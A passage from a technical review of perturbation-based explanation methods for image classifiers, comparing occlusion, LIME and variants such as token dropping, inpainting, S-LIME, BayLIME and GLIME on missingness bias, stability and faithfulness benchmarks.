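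The researchers also ran an ablation test to check whether the explanations identified patches that mattered. They removed the patches that an explanation ranked highest and counted how often the label stayed the same. For each network they compared four rankings: one from its own LIME explanation, one from the explanation of an identical network trained from a different random start, one from the explanation of the other type of network, and a random one. On ResNet-50, removing the top-ranked patches changed the label at about the same rate for all four rankings.

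The test also blacked out patches, so this result doesn't prove that ResNet-50's explanations were as bad as random ones. If black squares change the label wherever they are, the test can't distinguish a good ranking from a bad one. Jain and colleagues likewise attribute the result to bias during the evaluation. Even if the explanation was good, a user relying on such a test would have no evidence that it was better than chance.

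### Dropping tokens in a vision transformer

A vision transformer can process an image with patches missing. It cuts the image into patches of 16 × 16 pixels and turns each into a token, a list of numbers that represents the patch and its position. The later layers use attention, which lets each token use information from the others and works for any number of tokens. To remove a patch, Jain and colleagues delete its token before these layers and put nothing in its place. The other tokens keep their original positions.

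ViT-S, a small vision transformer with roughly as many weights as ResNet-50, did much better under this treatment. It labelled the damaged flatworm pictures "flatworm" or "sea slug". With half the patches missing, its labels were still evenly spread over the classes, and the labels that changed were usually still related to the picture. In the ablation test, removing regions in the order given by its own LIME explanation changed the label fastest, followed by the order from an identical transformer with a different random initialization. The random ranking and ResNet-50's ranking had little effect.

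Token dropping gives identical explanations for the eight colours only because it uses no fill colour. The ablation test is better evidence, since an explanation could be consistent and still wrong.

Part of the improvement comes from the type of network, not from dropping tokens. When Jain and colleagues blacked out pixels for the transformer too, it still showed much less bias than ResNet-50, though more than when its tokens were dropped.

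Token dropping requires access to the network's internals, so LIME is no longer a black-box method when it uses token dropping. The positions of the remaining tokens still reveal the rough shape of the removed region.

Superpixels cause a further difficulty because they don't follow the token grid. Jain and colleagues drop every token that contains any hidden pixel. They describe the extra area removed as slight, but it can be substantial for small regions. A 20 × 20 pixel square overlaps between four and nine tokens, so hiding it alone removes 2.6 to 5.8 times its area. The excess shrinks when LIME hides neighbouring superpixels together, because they share tokens.

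### Retraining the classifier or correcting its output

A convolutional network can also learn to handle missing patches. Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 on images with half the patches blacked out at random. The retrained network kept its original label for longer as patches were removed. Its LIME explanations also passed the ablation test, with the network's own explanation doing better than the other three. The transformer behaved much the same with and without such training.

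This is convincing evidence that much of the original problem arose because the network was unfamiliar with black squares. However, an explanation of the retrained ResNet-50 may not apply to the classifier already in use, because the two networks may rely on different features. Developers can avoid this problem by training on masked images from the start and deploying that network. A training run for ResNet-50 took about 20 hours on four graphics processors.

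*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) compared several remedies on ViT-B16, a larger vision transformer, using brain scans, chest X-rays and microscope images of breast tissue. Blacking out irrelevant areas of one brain scan changed the label from "tumor" to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible.

They measured bias by comparing how often the classifier chose each class before and after hiding patches. If $p_c$ is the share of original images that receive class $c$ and $p'_c$ the share of perturbed ones, the measure is

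$$B = \sum_c p'_c \ln \frac{p'_c}{p_c}$$

It is zero if the shares stay the same. If two classes start out equally common, a value of 0.17 means that one has risen to about 78%.

On one of the three image collections, the unmodified classifier scored 0.170 when the hidden patches were black and 0.097 when they were filled with the dataset's mean colour. Making the transformer ignore the hidden patches, as Jain and colleagues had proposed, lowered the score only from 0.170 to 0.150. Retraining gave scores between 0.0007 and 0.027 across the three collections. So ignoring hidden patches does not solve the problem for every transformer and every kind of image.

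Sridhar and colleagues' own remedy adjusts the network's logits without changing the network. It replaces $z$, the list of logits for a perturbed image, with $Wz + b$. They choose $W$ and $b$ so that the corrected label matches the label of the complete image as often as possible. This lowered the measure from 0.170 to 0.009 and improved LIME's ranking of regions on the brain scans. The correction requires very little computing but can overfit when there are many classes.

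But the measure counts every shift between classes as bias. If the patches hide a tumour, "healthy" is a reasonable prediction from what remains, and a correction that restores "tumor" removes that reasonable response. Sridhar and colleagues report that the shift persisted when they avoided hiding the central patches, where tumours were most likely. Some of the shift was therefore real bias, but the figures don't show how much.

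*Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (2021) keeps the same classifier and fill. Its version of occlusion gives each perturbed image an "inlier score" for how normal it looks and uses that score to adjust the map. Giving odd-looking images less weight can reduce the importance wrongly assigned to regions, but it can also hide an important region if covering it always produces an odd-looking image.

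All these remedies assume that the classifier reacts to unfamiliar images by accident. But someone can also deliberately build a classifier that behaves differently on perturbed images, which hides what it normally relies on.

### Averaging over likely pixel values

Instead of choosing one fill, Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, average the classifier's output over many possible contents of the patch. Their method, prediction difference analysis, gives a precise meaning to the score for unknown content. If $w$ is the patch, $x_w$ its content and $x_{\setminus w}$ the rest of the image, the probability of class $c$ without the patch is

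$$p(c \mid x_{\setminus w}) = \sum_{x_w} p(x_w \mid x_{\setminus w})\; p(c \mid x_{\setminus w}, x_w)$$

Each possible content of the patch is weighted by its probability given the rest of the picture. Nobody can calculate the weighted sum exactly for photographs, so Zintgraf and colleagues estimate it from ten random samples per patch. They tried two ways of drawing the samples.

Marginal sampling ignores the surroundings and fills the hidden patch with pixels from the same location in other photographs. For a patch of 10 × 10 pixels, conditional sampling draws the contents from a normal distribution that fits the surrounding ring, which is two pixels wide. These samples can continue a colour or a gradient, but the narrow ring contains little information about larger objects.

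The method then compares odds, where the odds of a probability $p$ are $p/(1-p)$. The credit of the patch is

$$\mathrm{WE} = \log_2 \mathrm{odds}(c \mid x) - \log_2 \mathrm{odds}(c \mid x_{\setminus w})$$

Measured as a change in base-2 log-odds, a fall in probability from 0.90 to 0.50 scores 3.2, and a fall from 0.99 to 0.90 scores 3.5. A map of plain probability differences would show the second fall as much smaller, at 0.09 against 0.40. Each pixel's score is the average over all patches that cover it, as in Captum's occlusion.

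Zintgraf and colleagues found that conditional sampling produced maps more concentrated on the object than marginal sampling did. With marginal sampling, the map for a photograph of a saxophone overstated the importance of pixels that were easy to predict from their neighbours. They judged this by looking at examples, which is weak evidence that the conditional maps were more faithful.

Conditional sampling also changes what the map measures. A patch scores high only if it is both relevant to the class and hard to predict from its surroundings. A patch of blue sky surrounded by blue sky scores close to zero because nearly every sample is the same blue, even if the classifier relies heavily on the sky. Zintgraf and colleagues consider such pixels redundant.

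The method is slow. An image 224 pixels wide has 46,225 positions for a 10-pixel patch, so taking ten samples at each requires over 460,000 classifier runs. One map took an average of 20 minutes for AlexNet and 70 minutes for VGG on the hardware of the time.

### Inpainted versions of occlusion and LIME

Inpainting can use much more of the picture than a narrow ring, and needs only one fill for each perturbed image. Agarwal and Nguyen used DeepFill-v1 to inpaint the patch in occlusion (SP-G) and the superpixels in LIME (LIME-G), leaving the rest of each method unchanged. They explained the decisions of two ResNet-50 networks, one trained on ImageNet and the other on the scene dataset Places365, using 2,000 correctly classified photographs from each dataset.

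The benefit of inpainting is easiest to see away from the object. Covering a patch of 53 × 53 pixels outside the box drawn around the object changed the class probability by 0.09 on average when the patch was grey, and by 0.04 when it was inpainted. The background is sometimes relevant, but because the change was less than half as large with a natural-looking patch, the grey square itself probably caused part of the larger change.

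The inpainted versions also had better deletion scores, where lower is better.

| Photographs | Occlusion, grey | SP-G | LIME, grey | LIME-G |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet | 0.200 | 0.177 | 0.136 | 0.117 |
| Places365 | 0.256 | 0.194 | 0.192 | 0.158 |

This test removed pixels by setting them to zero, which is grey for these networks. Using the same fill for the explanation and the test would have favoured the grey versions, so the improvement is not simply a result of matching fills.

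The inpainter DeepFill-v1 was good at replacing a bird with background, but when Agarwal and Nguyen gave it only the bird, it filled the background with feathers and beaks. LIME hides random superpixels, so the inpainter often has to fill in parts of both the object and the background at once.

Inpainting didn't clearly make occlusion maps less sensitive to patch size. Agarwal and Nguyen compared maps made with patches from 5 to 53 pixels wide. On ImageNet, inpainting raised a measure of the maps' visual similarity from 0.70 to 0.78 but lowered their average rank correlation from 0.40 to 0.32, with large variation between photographs.

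### LILI and its larger masks

*Inpainting Insights* introduces LILI (Leveraging Inpainting for Local Interpretability), a modified LIME that fills hidden superpixels with LaMa, a newer inpainting network, and extends the hidden area a few pixels beyond each superpixel.

The paper's main example is a photograph that InceptionV3 classifies as "band-aid". LIME missed the plaster with each of eight simple fills: black, the superpixel's own mean colour, the mean colour of the image or of the neighbouring superpixels, and four kinds of median colour. LILI ranked the plaster first. The example shows that none of these fills always works. However, the researchers chose it because ordinary LIME fails on it, so it is weak evidence of how often LILI would help.

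They also compared the methods on randomly selected ImageNet photographs. The saliency metric in the table crops the image to the region that the explanation marks as important and classifies the crop. Lower values are better, and small crops with a high class probability score low. Image distance is the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the perturbed images with real ones using the internal activations of an Inception network.

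| Measure | LIME, mean colour | LIME-G | LILI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement between ten runs (higher is better) | 0.889 | 0.723 | 0.852 |
| Image distance (lower is better) | 30.5 | 56.5 | 6.7 |
| Saliency metric, masks not widened | −1.625 | −1.637 | −1.766 |
| Saliency metric, masks widened by 3 pixels | | −1.699 | −1.816 |
| Saliency metric, masks widened by 8 pixels | | −1.744 | −1.692 |
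| Seconds per explanation, masks not widened | 4.4 | 8.7 | 12.1 |

LILI's best saliency value is 0.19 lower than LIME's, which for crops of the same size corresponds to a relative increase of about 21% in class probability. This gain is modest compared with the variation between photographs, since the middle half of LILI's values spans more than 1. Widening the masks by three pixels helped slightly, but widening them by eight made LILI worse than leaving them unwidened.

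The agreement figures are averages of Kendall's $W$ over 100 photographs, for the ten superpixels with the largest average coefficients. $W$ is 1 if all runs rank the superpixels identically. For $m$ runs without ties, it is related to the average rank correlation $\bar\rho$ between pairs of runs by

$$\bar\rho = \frac{mW - 1}{m - 1}$$

The three figures therefore correspond to average correlations of about 0.88 for LIME, 0.69 for LIME-G and 0.84 for LILI. The paper suggests two reasons why inpainting makes the rankings less stable. A superpixel's mean colour is always the same, but its inpainted content depends on which other superpixels are hidden. Widened masks also overlap, so hiding one superpixel removes part of its neighbours.

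Agarwal and Nguyen had found the opposite for LIME-G. Over five runs with 50 superpixels, its average rank correlation was 0.67, compared with 0.57 for LIME. With 150 superpixels, the figures were 0.38 and 0.16. But their version of LIME used grey fill and 500 perturbed images, while the LILI experiments used mean colour and LIME's default settings, normally 1,000 images. Grey fill often pushes the class score close to zero whatever it hides, which leaves little variation for LIME to fit. Mean colour avoids this in many photographs. The two results are compatible if inpainting is more stable than grey fill but less stable than mean colour.

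### When the generator restores the evidence

An inpainter that is too good may restore what LIME is meant to remove. In an example from the LILI paper, one hidden superpixel contained three rose hips. Quickshift had left thin traces of the fruit outside the superpixel's border, and LaMa reconstructed the rose hips from them. The class probability stayed high, so LIME would have underestimated the fruit's importance. When the researchers widened the mask by eight pixels, LaMa filled the gap with background and the probability fell sharply.

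This reply works when the clues lie just outside the border, but they can be anywhere in the picture. If a mask hides a dog's nose and leaves the rest of its head, a good inpainter will paint a new nose even if the mask covers the original exactly. Suppose a classifier gives "dog" a score of 0.9 if it detects a nose and 0.1 otherwise. Covering the nose with grey lowers the score by 0.8, provided the classifier doesn't mistake the grey for something else. If the inpainter paints a convincing nose nine times out of ten, the average score is 0.82, so the nose is credited with a drop of only 0.08.

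The smaller number is defensible under prediction difference analysis, which measures what a region contributes beyond its surroundings. The nose adds little information to a picture that already shows a dog's head, so a low score is correct by that measure. But the score is misleading as a guide to which pixels the classifier uses, because this classifier uses only the nose. An inpainted explanation can therefore look more natural while being less faithful to the classifier.

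The same problem affects the comparison of image distances. The LILI experiment compared 10,000 photographs with their perturbed versions, so an inpainter that restored every hidden region perfectly would score almost zero. LaMa's low value shows that its images look real to the network, but not that LaMa removed the evidence.

More powerful generators may restore hidden content more often, and they can also add evidence for something else. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) uses Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, to repaint regions as the classifier's second choice of class. It repaints at most half the image, because beyond that Stable Diffusion often just adds another object of that class. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) uses Stable Diffusion to replace or remove whole objects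 or the background in drone photographs. Masks that cover a whole object leave fewer clues for restoring it, but they can't show which part of the object mattered.

A simple precaution is to look at some of the perturbed images before trusting the heat map. They make it easy to spot problems that the map doesn't show, such as repainted rose hips or a grid of grey holes labelled "crossword puzzle".

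## Repeated runs and the stability of LIME explanations

Occlusion maps are identical across runs with the same settings, because the patch covers the same positions. LIME draws a new random set of perturbed images on each run, so its coefficients change even if the image, classifier and settings stay the same.

LIME's random draw of perturbed images depends on the seed, a number that starts the program's random choices. Explanations can also change when the user alters the image slightly, for example by adding a little noise, or changes a setting, such as the fill used for hidden superpixels. Variation between seeds is error, because every run estimates the same coefficients. Differences between images or settings may be correct, because the classifier's scores also change.

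A larger sample reduces only the variation between seeds. *GLIME* compared six fills and found that the average Jaccard index between their choices of the most important superpixel was below 0.7, even with more than 2,000 perturbed images per run. Quickshift also uses a random seed, so a test of sampling error has to keep the segmentation fixed, as the *GLIME* experiments did.

### How many perturbed images a stable ranking needs

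Garreau and Mardaoui proved that the coefficients settle as the sample grows, but their bound is far too high to use as a guide. Ordinary regression theory gives a more practical estimate. Suppose all perturbed images have the same weight, there is no ridge penalty, and the surrogate model's errors have a standard deviation of $s$. With $N$ images and $d$ superpixels, the standard error of a coefficient is roughly

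$$\mathrm{SE} \approx \frac{2s}{\sqrt{N-d}}$$

The 2 appears because the on/off values have a standard deviation of ½. Subtracting $d$ accounts for the number of coefficients the regression estimates from the same data.

For example, suppose $s$ is 0.1 and two superpixels have true coefficients of 0.05 and 0.04. The last column gives the chance that a run ranks them in the wrong order.

| Perturbed images | Superpixels | Standard error | Chance of the wrong order |
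| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 250 | 20 | 0.013 | 30% |
| 250 | 200 | 0.028 | 40% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 0.006 | 13% |
| 1,000 | 200 | 0.007 | 16% |
| 4,000 | 20 | 0.003 | 1% |
| 4,000 | 200 | 0.003 | 1% |

As with RISE, halving the error takes about four times as many images. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves a bound that scales the same way with the error for C-LIME, a variant for continuous inputs. The paper's proof that C-LIME is robust applies to the average over infinitely many samples, so a real run also has sampling error.

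The number of superpixels has little effect on the standard error unless it is close to the number of images. But a finer segmentation usually shrinks the coefficients and the gaps between them. If the gap in this example fell from 0.01 to 0.0025, 39% of runs with 1,000 images and 80 superpixels would put the two coefficients in the wrong order.

For a gap of $g$ and a 5% chance of the wrong order, the required sample is about

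$$N \approx d + \frac{8\,s^2\,(1.645)^2}{g^2}$$

This gives about 2,200 images for a gap of 0.01 and about 35,000 for a gap of 0.0025. Users know neither $s$ nor $g$ before the first run, so they can't choose the number of images in advance.

### S-LIME: a statistical test for the sample size

Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, let the program find the number itself. Their method builds the surrogate model one feature at a time. At each step, it takes the two features that correlate most strongly with the part of the classifier's output that the model doesn't yet explain. If $\hat c_1$ and $\hat c_2$ are the strengths of these two relationships, the program accepts the stronger feature only if

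$$\hat c_1 - \hat c_2 > Z_\alpha \sqrt{\frac{2v}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of samples and $v$ measures how much the difference between the two features varies from one sample to the next. $Z_\alpha$ depends on the chosen confidence level and is 1.645 for 95%. The 2 is there because a repeated run would have its own random error.

If the gap is too small, the program estimates how many samples would be enough, generates them and starts again. For example, if the gap equals $\sqrt{2v/n}$ with 1,000 samples but would have to be 1.645 times that, the new number is $1000 \times 1.645^2$, or about 2,700. If the gap were half as large, the program would need about 10,800. When two features are equally important, no number of samples is enough, so the user sets an upper limit on the number.

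Zhou and colleagues explained one tumour classification and two predictions of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, 20 times each. For the tumour and the first sepsis patient, the table gives the average Jaccard index between the runs' lists of most important features.

| Features in the list | Tumour, LIME | Tumour, S-LIME | Sepsis, LIME | Sepsis, S-LIME |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
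| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.26 | 1.00 |

The tumour data had 30 features. The sepsis data had 600, from 25 measurements at 24 points in time, which helps to explain why ordinary LIME did so much worse there. LIME used 1,000 samples on both datasets, while S-LIME could use up to 10,000 on the tumour data and 100,000 on the sepsis data. Much of the improvement may therefore come from larger samples. Isolating the benefit of the test would require giving ordinary LIME the same number of samples.

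None of these experiments used photographs. Zhou and colleagues expect the same kind of test to work with any procedure that adds or removes features one at a time, but LIME's default for images has no such step because it keeps all the superpixels. Computing time is another obstacle, since classifying 100,000 perturbed images would take about 17 minutes at 100 images a second.

### BayLIME: combining the sample with prior knowledge

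A larger sample may not be possible when time is short. In *BayLIME*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2020) give the example of a photograph that Inception V3 classified as a Bernese mountain dog. On their equipment, 20 seconds allowed only about 100 perturbed images, and three runs of LIME gave noticeably different explanations.

BayLIME adds an estimate from another source, called the prior. This could be the explanation of a similar image, the output of another explanation method such as Grad-CAM, or the result of separate tests of the network. In the simplest case, with one superpixel and no constant, let $\mu_0$ be the prior's value for the coefficient and $\hat\beta$ the estimate from $n$ perturbed images. The combined coefficient is

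$$\mu_n = \frac{\lambda}{\lambda + \alpha w n/2}\,\mu_0 + \frac{\alpha w n/2}{\lambda + \alpha w n/2}\,\hat\beta$$

where $\lambda$ expresses confidence in the prior, $w$ is the weight of each image and $\alpha$ is one divided by the variance of the surrogate's errors. The factor of ½ reflects that the superpixel is visible in half of the images.

With 100 images, a weight of 0.5 and errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, $\alpha w n/2$ is 2,500. A prior with a standard deviation of 0.02 also has a $\lambda$ of 2,500, so it counts as much as all the images together. If the prior is 0.20 and two runs estimate 0.38 and 0.42, the combined values are 0.29 and 0.31, which halves the difference between the runs. But if the true coefficient is 0.40, both combined values are much further from it than the original estimates were.

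Zhao and colleagues report that BayLIME made repeated explanations more consistent and less sensitive to the kernel width. They measure sensitivity by dividing the change in the coefficients by the change in width for pairs of widths, then taking the median. They also report better fidelity than LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM, based on deletion and insertion scores and on tests with networks that have a planted trigger the explanation should highlight. The fidelity tests matter because a strong prior makes explanations more consistent even when the prior is wrong.

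BayLIME can also run without prior knowledge, setting $\mu_0$ to zero and estimating $\lambda$ and $\alpha$ from the sample. This pulls all coefficients towards zero, much like LIME's ridge penalty. If it shrinks them by roughly the same proportion, their ranking barely changes.

### GLIME: changing how the images are drawn

*GLIME* attributes much of LIME's instability to the tiny weights given to perturbed images, which let the ridge penalty dominate the fit. With L2 distance between on/off vectors and a kernel width of 0.25, an image with half of its 20 superpixels hidden has a weight of about $10^{-70}$.

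The experiments ran LIME on 100 ImageNet photographs with ten seeds each. For ResNet18, the lists of the top 20 superpixels agreed poorly across seeds, with an average Jaccard index of about 0.4 even when LIME used more than 2,000 perturbed images. Two random lists would score about 0.2 on an image with 60 superpixels and 0.33 on one with 40.

But the researchers had replaced the official code's cosine distance with L2, so their result doesn't describe LIME's default behaviour. When they widened the kernel to 5, the weights rose to about 0.45 for an image with 40 superpixels, and removing the weights or the penalty made little difference to stability. *Inpainting Insights*, which kept most of LIME's defaults, found strong agreement between runs.

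One version of the new method, GLIME-Binomial, gives every image the same weight and instead draws images close to the original more often. It hides each superpixel independently with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{1/\sigma^2}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the kernel width. With unlimited samples, it gives the same coefficients as LIME with L2 distance. *GLIME* also proves that GLIME-Binomial has a much lower bound on the number of samples needed. However, both bounds only specify numbers that are sufficient, so their ratio does not show how many more samples LIME actually needs.

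Another version, GLIME-Gauss, adds random noise to the image instead of hiding superpixels. The table gives the agreement between the top-20 lists with 1,024 samples.

| Kernel width | Chance that GLIME-Binomial hides a superpixel | Agreement, GLIME-Binomial | Agreement, GLIME-Gauss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 0.00001% | 0.998 | 0.911 |
| 0.5 | 1.8% | 0.772 | 0.912 |
| 1 | 27% | 0.725 | 0.915 |
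| 5 | 49% | 0.661 | 0.910 |

The near-perfect agreement in the first row is suspicious. For an image with 60 superpixels, the formula implies that fewer than one run in a hundred would hide any of them. Every other run would use 1,024 copies of the original photograph, which contain no information about which superpixel matters. The program could still return the same list each time if it always broke ties the same way. *GLIME* doesn't discuss this possibility, and its program may not have followed the formula exactly. Agreement is much lower at the widths where GLIME-Binomial hides a useful number of superpixels.

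GLIME-Gauss doesn't have this problem and needs no fill. But it measures how the classifier responds to slight changes in a region rather than to the region's removal. A very confident network may barely react to noise on a dog's face and still change its prediction when the face is removed.

### SLICE: removing superpixels with unreliable signs

Estimates of small coefficients can change sign between runs. With a standard error of 0.006, a superpixel whose true coefficient is 0.003 gets a negative estimate in about 31% of runs, compared with fewer than 0.1% of runs for one whose true coefficient is 0.02.

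SLICE, which Bora and colleagues introduced in 2024, drops superpixels whose coefficients have an unreliable sign and adapts how it perturbs the image. This should remove some of the irrelevant regions that LIME highlights by chance. But when an object is finely divided, each piece may have only a small coefficient, and SLICE could discard pieces that matter together.

Knab and colleagues ran SLICE eight times on each of 50 images, with regions from either Segment Anything (SAM) or quickshift. On average, the weights of 2.6 regions per image changed sign with SAM and 31.3 with quickshift, although the rankings were similarly consistent. The researchers attribute the difference in sign changes to quickshift's larger number of regions. A ranking can stay stable while many signs change if the affected regions have weights near zero. The test did not include ordinary LIME, so it can't show how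 much SLICE helped.

### Do the variants help when there are few regions?

In their main experiments, Knab and colleagues compared LIME with S-LIME, GLIME and BayLIME on images with about 21 regions. They explained each image 16 times, using 256 perturbed images per run, and calculated the standard deviation of each coefficient. The table gives the average standard deviation, with a range for the five segmentation methods.

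| Network | LIME | S-LIME | GLIME | BayLIME |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EfficientNetB4 | 0.010–0.012 | 0.010–0.012 | 0.010–0.012 | 0.010–0.012 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.018–0.021 | 0.018–0.021 | 0.015–0.018 | 0.017–0.021 |
| Vision transformer | 0.013–0.018 | 0.013–0.018 | 0.013–0.019 | 0.013–0.018 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.011–0.012 | 0.011–0.012 | 0.011–0.013 | 0.011–0.012 |

GLIME was slightly more stable on ResNet-101, but not on the other networks. The values for EfficientNetB4 match the regression formula's predictions if the surrogate's errors have a standard deviation of about 0.08.

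The comparison left out the main strengths of BayLIME and S-LIME. Knab and colleagues ran BayLIME without prior knowledge, to avoid favouring one method. They also list 256 samples per image for every variant, although S-LIME's main advantage is that it can draw more. Its running times were close to LIME's, which suggests that it rarely did. The results are good evidence that the variants are unnecessary with about 21 regions and these settings, but they don't show how well S-LIME or BayLIME would work on an image with hundreds of superpixels.

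When Knab and colleagues split the most important SAM regions into smaller parts, the average standard deviation for EfficientNetB4 rose from 0.010 to between 0.014 and 0.016, depending on the variant.

### Small changes to the image

In 2018, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola demonstrated a different kind of instability, in which slight changes to the input changed the results of several explanation methods. For LIME, such a test can combine changes in the classifier's scores, new segment borders and variation from a new random sample. Running LIME again on the unchanged image shows how much of the difference comes from sampling alone. Keeping the original segmentation removes the effect of the borders. Tests with noisy digits by Hryniewska and colleagues suggest that this effect can be substantial.

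Knab and colleagues added random noise to their 100 test images and repeated the preservation check, which keeps only the highlighted regions, and the deletion check, which hides them. These are the results for EfficientNetB4 with ordinary LIME.

| Segmentation | Preservation, original | Preservation, noise | Deletion, original | Deletion, noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAM | 77 | 76 | 72 | 68 |
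| SLIC | 74 | 72 | 39 | 40 |
| Quickshift | 68 | 58 | 33 | 32 |
| Felzenszwalb | 71 | 62 | 43 | 39 |
| Watershed | 79 | 71 | 44 | 48 |

Noise reduced the preservation results most for quickshift, Felzenszwalb and watershed, and hardly at all for SAM and SLIC. But the checks don't measure whether LIME highlighted the same regions with and without noise, so an explanation could move to another part of the dog and still pass.

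An explanation should sometimes change even when the image changes only a little. If the shape detector described earlier has a brightness threshold of 0.5, darkening the shape from 0.51 to 0.49 changes the score from 1 to 0. A faithful explanation has to change too, although a person would see no difference between the images.

### Stable explanations can still be wrong

The easiest way to make LIME repeatable is to use the same random seed for every run. The explanations then agree perfectly, but each still contains the sampling error of that one sample. DLIME, a variant designed mainly for tabular data, avoids random sampling by using clustering to select examples from the training data. *GLIME* points out that DLIME may still approximate the classifier poorly near the case being explained.

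Disagreement between seeds is more informative than agreement. If two runs rank different superpixels first, at least one of them has the wrong order for the coefficients that LIME is meant to estimate. If they agree, the sample may be large enough, but this doesn't show that the explanation is accurate, since a program that always highlighted the centre of the picture would also agree across seeds. The coefficients may still misrepresent the classifier because of the segmentation, the fill or the linear model.

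In *Inpainting Insights*, LIME with its default fill was more repeatable than either inpainting method, but it missed the plaster in the "band-aid" photograph. If the fill causes such an error, using more perturbed images only makes the error more consistent.

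## Benchmarks that score the maps for faithfulness and localisation

Two recent studies scored occlusion and LIME alongside other methods. Their measures include removal tests, such as the deletion and insertion scores, and localisation tests, which compare a map with the actual or assumed location of the evidence.

### Ten measures on satellite and aerial images

*On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (Klotz, Burgert and Demir, 2025) used three datasets of overhead images. BigEarthNet has satellite images of 120 × 120 pixels with ten spectral bands, DeepGlobe has ordinary colour images of the same size, and Five Billion Pixels has four-band images of 256 × 256 pixels. One image can show several kinds of land, such as forest and farmland, and the classifier scores each kind separately.

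They compared occlusion and LIME with Grad-CAM and two methods that pass credit backwards through the network's layers, DeepLIFT and LRP. The occlusion patch was 50 pixels wide, with a stride of 10 and a fill of zero. It covered 17% of the area of each smaller image but only 4% of each larger one. LIME used 15 SLIC superpixels.

The table averages the results over the three collections, with 1,024 test images from each. Higher is better on every measure.

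| Measure | What earns a high score | Occlusion | LIME | Best of the other three | Random map |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faithfulness estimate | Credit of hidden pixels matches the fall in score | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.71 (Grad-CAM) | 0.40 |
| Iterative removal | Score falls fast as top segments disappear | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.61 (Grad-CAM, DeepLIFT) | 0.47 |
| Average sensitivity | Map changes little on average under slight noise | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.77 (Grad-CAM) | 0.85 |
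| Local Lipschitz estimate | Largest change under slight noise is small | 0.65 | 0.34 | 1.00 (DeepLIFT) | 0.61 |
| Top-k intersection | Top pixels lie on the right kind of land | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.57 (Grad-CAM) | 0.50 |
| Relevance rank accuracy | The same, with as many top pixels as the region has | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.47 (Grad-CAM, DeepLIFT) | 0.40 |
| Sparseness | A few pixels hold most of the credit | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.67 (DeepLIFT) | 0.11 |
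| Complexity | The credit has low entropy | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.58 (Grad-CAM) | 0.01 |
| Random logit | Maps for two classes differ | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.78 (Grad-CAM) | 0.97 |
| Weight randomisation | Map becomes more complex when the network's weights are random | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.61 (DeepLIFT) | 0.26 |

Of the five methods, occlusion ranked first on the faithfulness estimate and last on sparseness. LIME ranked last on four measures and scored worse than a random map on two of them. One is the local Lipschitz estimate, which divides the change in the map by the change in the image. LIME's map changes slightly whenever LIME draws new perturbed images, and dividing that change by a tiny change in the image gives a very large value, which probably explains much of LIME's poor score.

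Random maps had the highest average on two measures, average sensitivity and random logit. They change little on average when the image changes, and they differ between classes, but they contain no information about the classifier. A good score on either measure is therefore weak evidence that a map reflects the classifier.

Large areas of similar land cause trouble for both methods. When Klotz and colleagues covered part of a field in one DeepGlobe image with black, the probability of "agricultural land" rose from 0.90 to 0.99, and it was still 0.38 when black covered most of the image. LIME's linear model has little to fit, because the prediction barely changes until most superpixels are hidden. On the ten-band images, where zero is an unnatural value in some bands, occlusion scored only 0.48 on iterative removal, close to the 0.44 for a random map.

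The measures of localisation and simplicity don't suit such images either. If forest covers the whole picture, every map scores 1 for localisation. In another example, occlusion correctly spread its credit over a forest that filled nearly the whole image and scored 0.08 for sparseness, while an LRP map concentrated on one small area scored 0.47.

Klotz and colleagues also tested the measures by adding noise to the images or to the networks' weights. A reliable measure should give similar scores when the noise leaves the predicted class unchanged and different scores when the noise changes it. The local Lipschitz estimate was the most reliable, scoring 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1. Iterative removal got 0.60, the faithfulness estimate 0.56, and the two localisation measures just over 0.5. The researchers note that a reliable measure isn't necessarily valid. For example, average sensitivity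 got 0.68 for reliability even though it ranked random maps highest.

Grad-CAM had the best average over all ten measures, and Klotz and colleagues recommend it as a general baseline. It was also the fastest, taking 0.12 seconds per map on DeepGlobe, compared with 2.04 for occlusion and 28.63 for LIME. But the average gives sparseness and stability as much weight as faithfulness, so someone who only wants to know which regions change the class score has less reason to prefer Grad-CAM.

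### From small photographs to gigapixel slides

*A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia, 2026) introduces WaFR and compares it with 12 other methods that hide parts of an image. WaFR hides large squares first, subdivides only those with a large effect, then uses random masks to rank the remaining areas. The other methods used their authors' recommended settings where possible. Occlusion used a patch one seventh as wide as the image with no overlap, and LIME used 50 SLIC superpixels and usually 1,000 perturbed images.

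The first test used 1,000 ImageNet photographs of 224 × 224 pixels, so the occlusion patch was 32 pixels wide. PartitionSHAP, one of the strongest competitors, estimates Shapley-style credits over a hierarchy of regions. Danese and colleagues also included two maps that ignore the classifier, a random one and one that is brightest in the centre.

| Map | Deletion, ResNet-50 (lower is better) | Insertion, ResNet-50 (higher is better) | Deletion, VGG16 | Insertion, VGG16 |
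| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Occlusion | 0.192 | 0.655 | 0.107 | 0.615 |
| LIME | 0.134 | 0.718 | 0.111 | 0.635 |
| RISE | 0.130 | 0.736 | 0.115 | 0.675 |
| PartitionSHAP | 0.066 | 0.734 | 0.051 | 0.659 |
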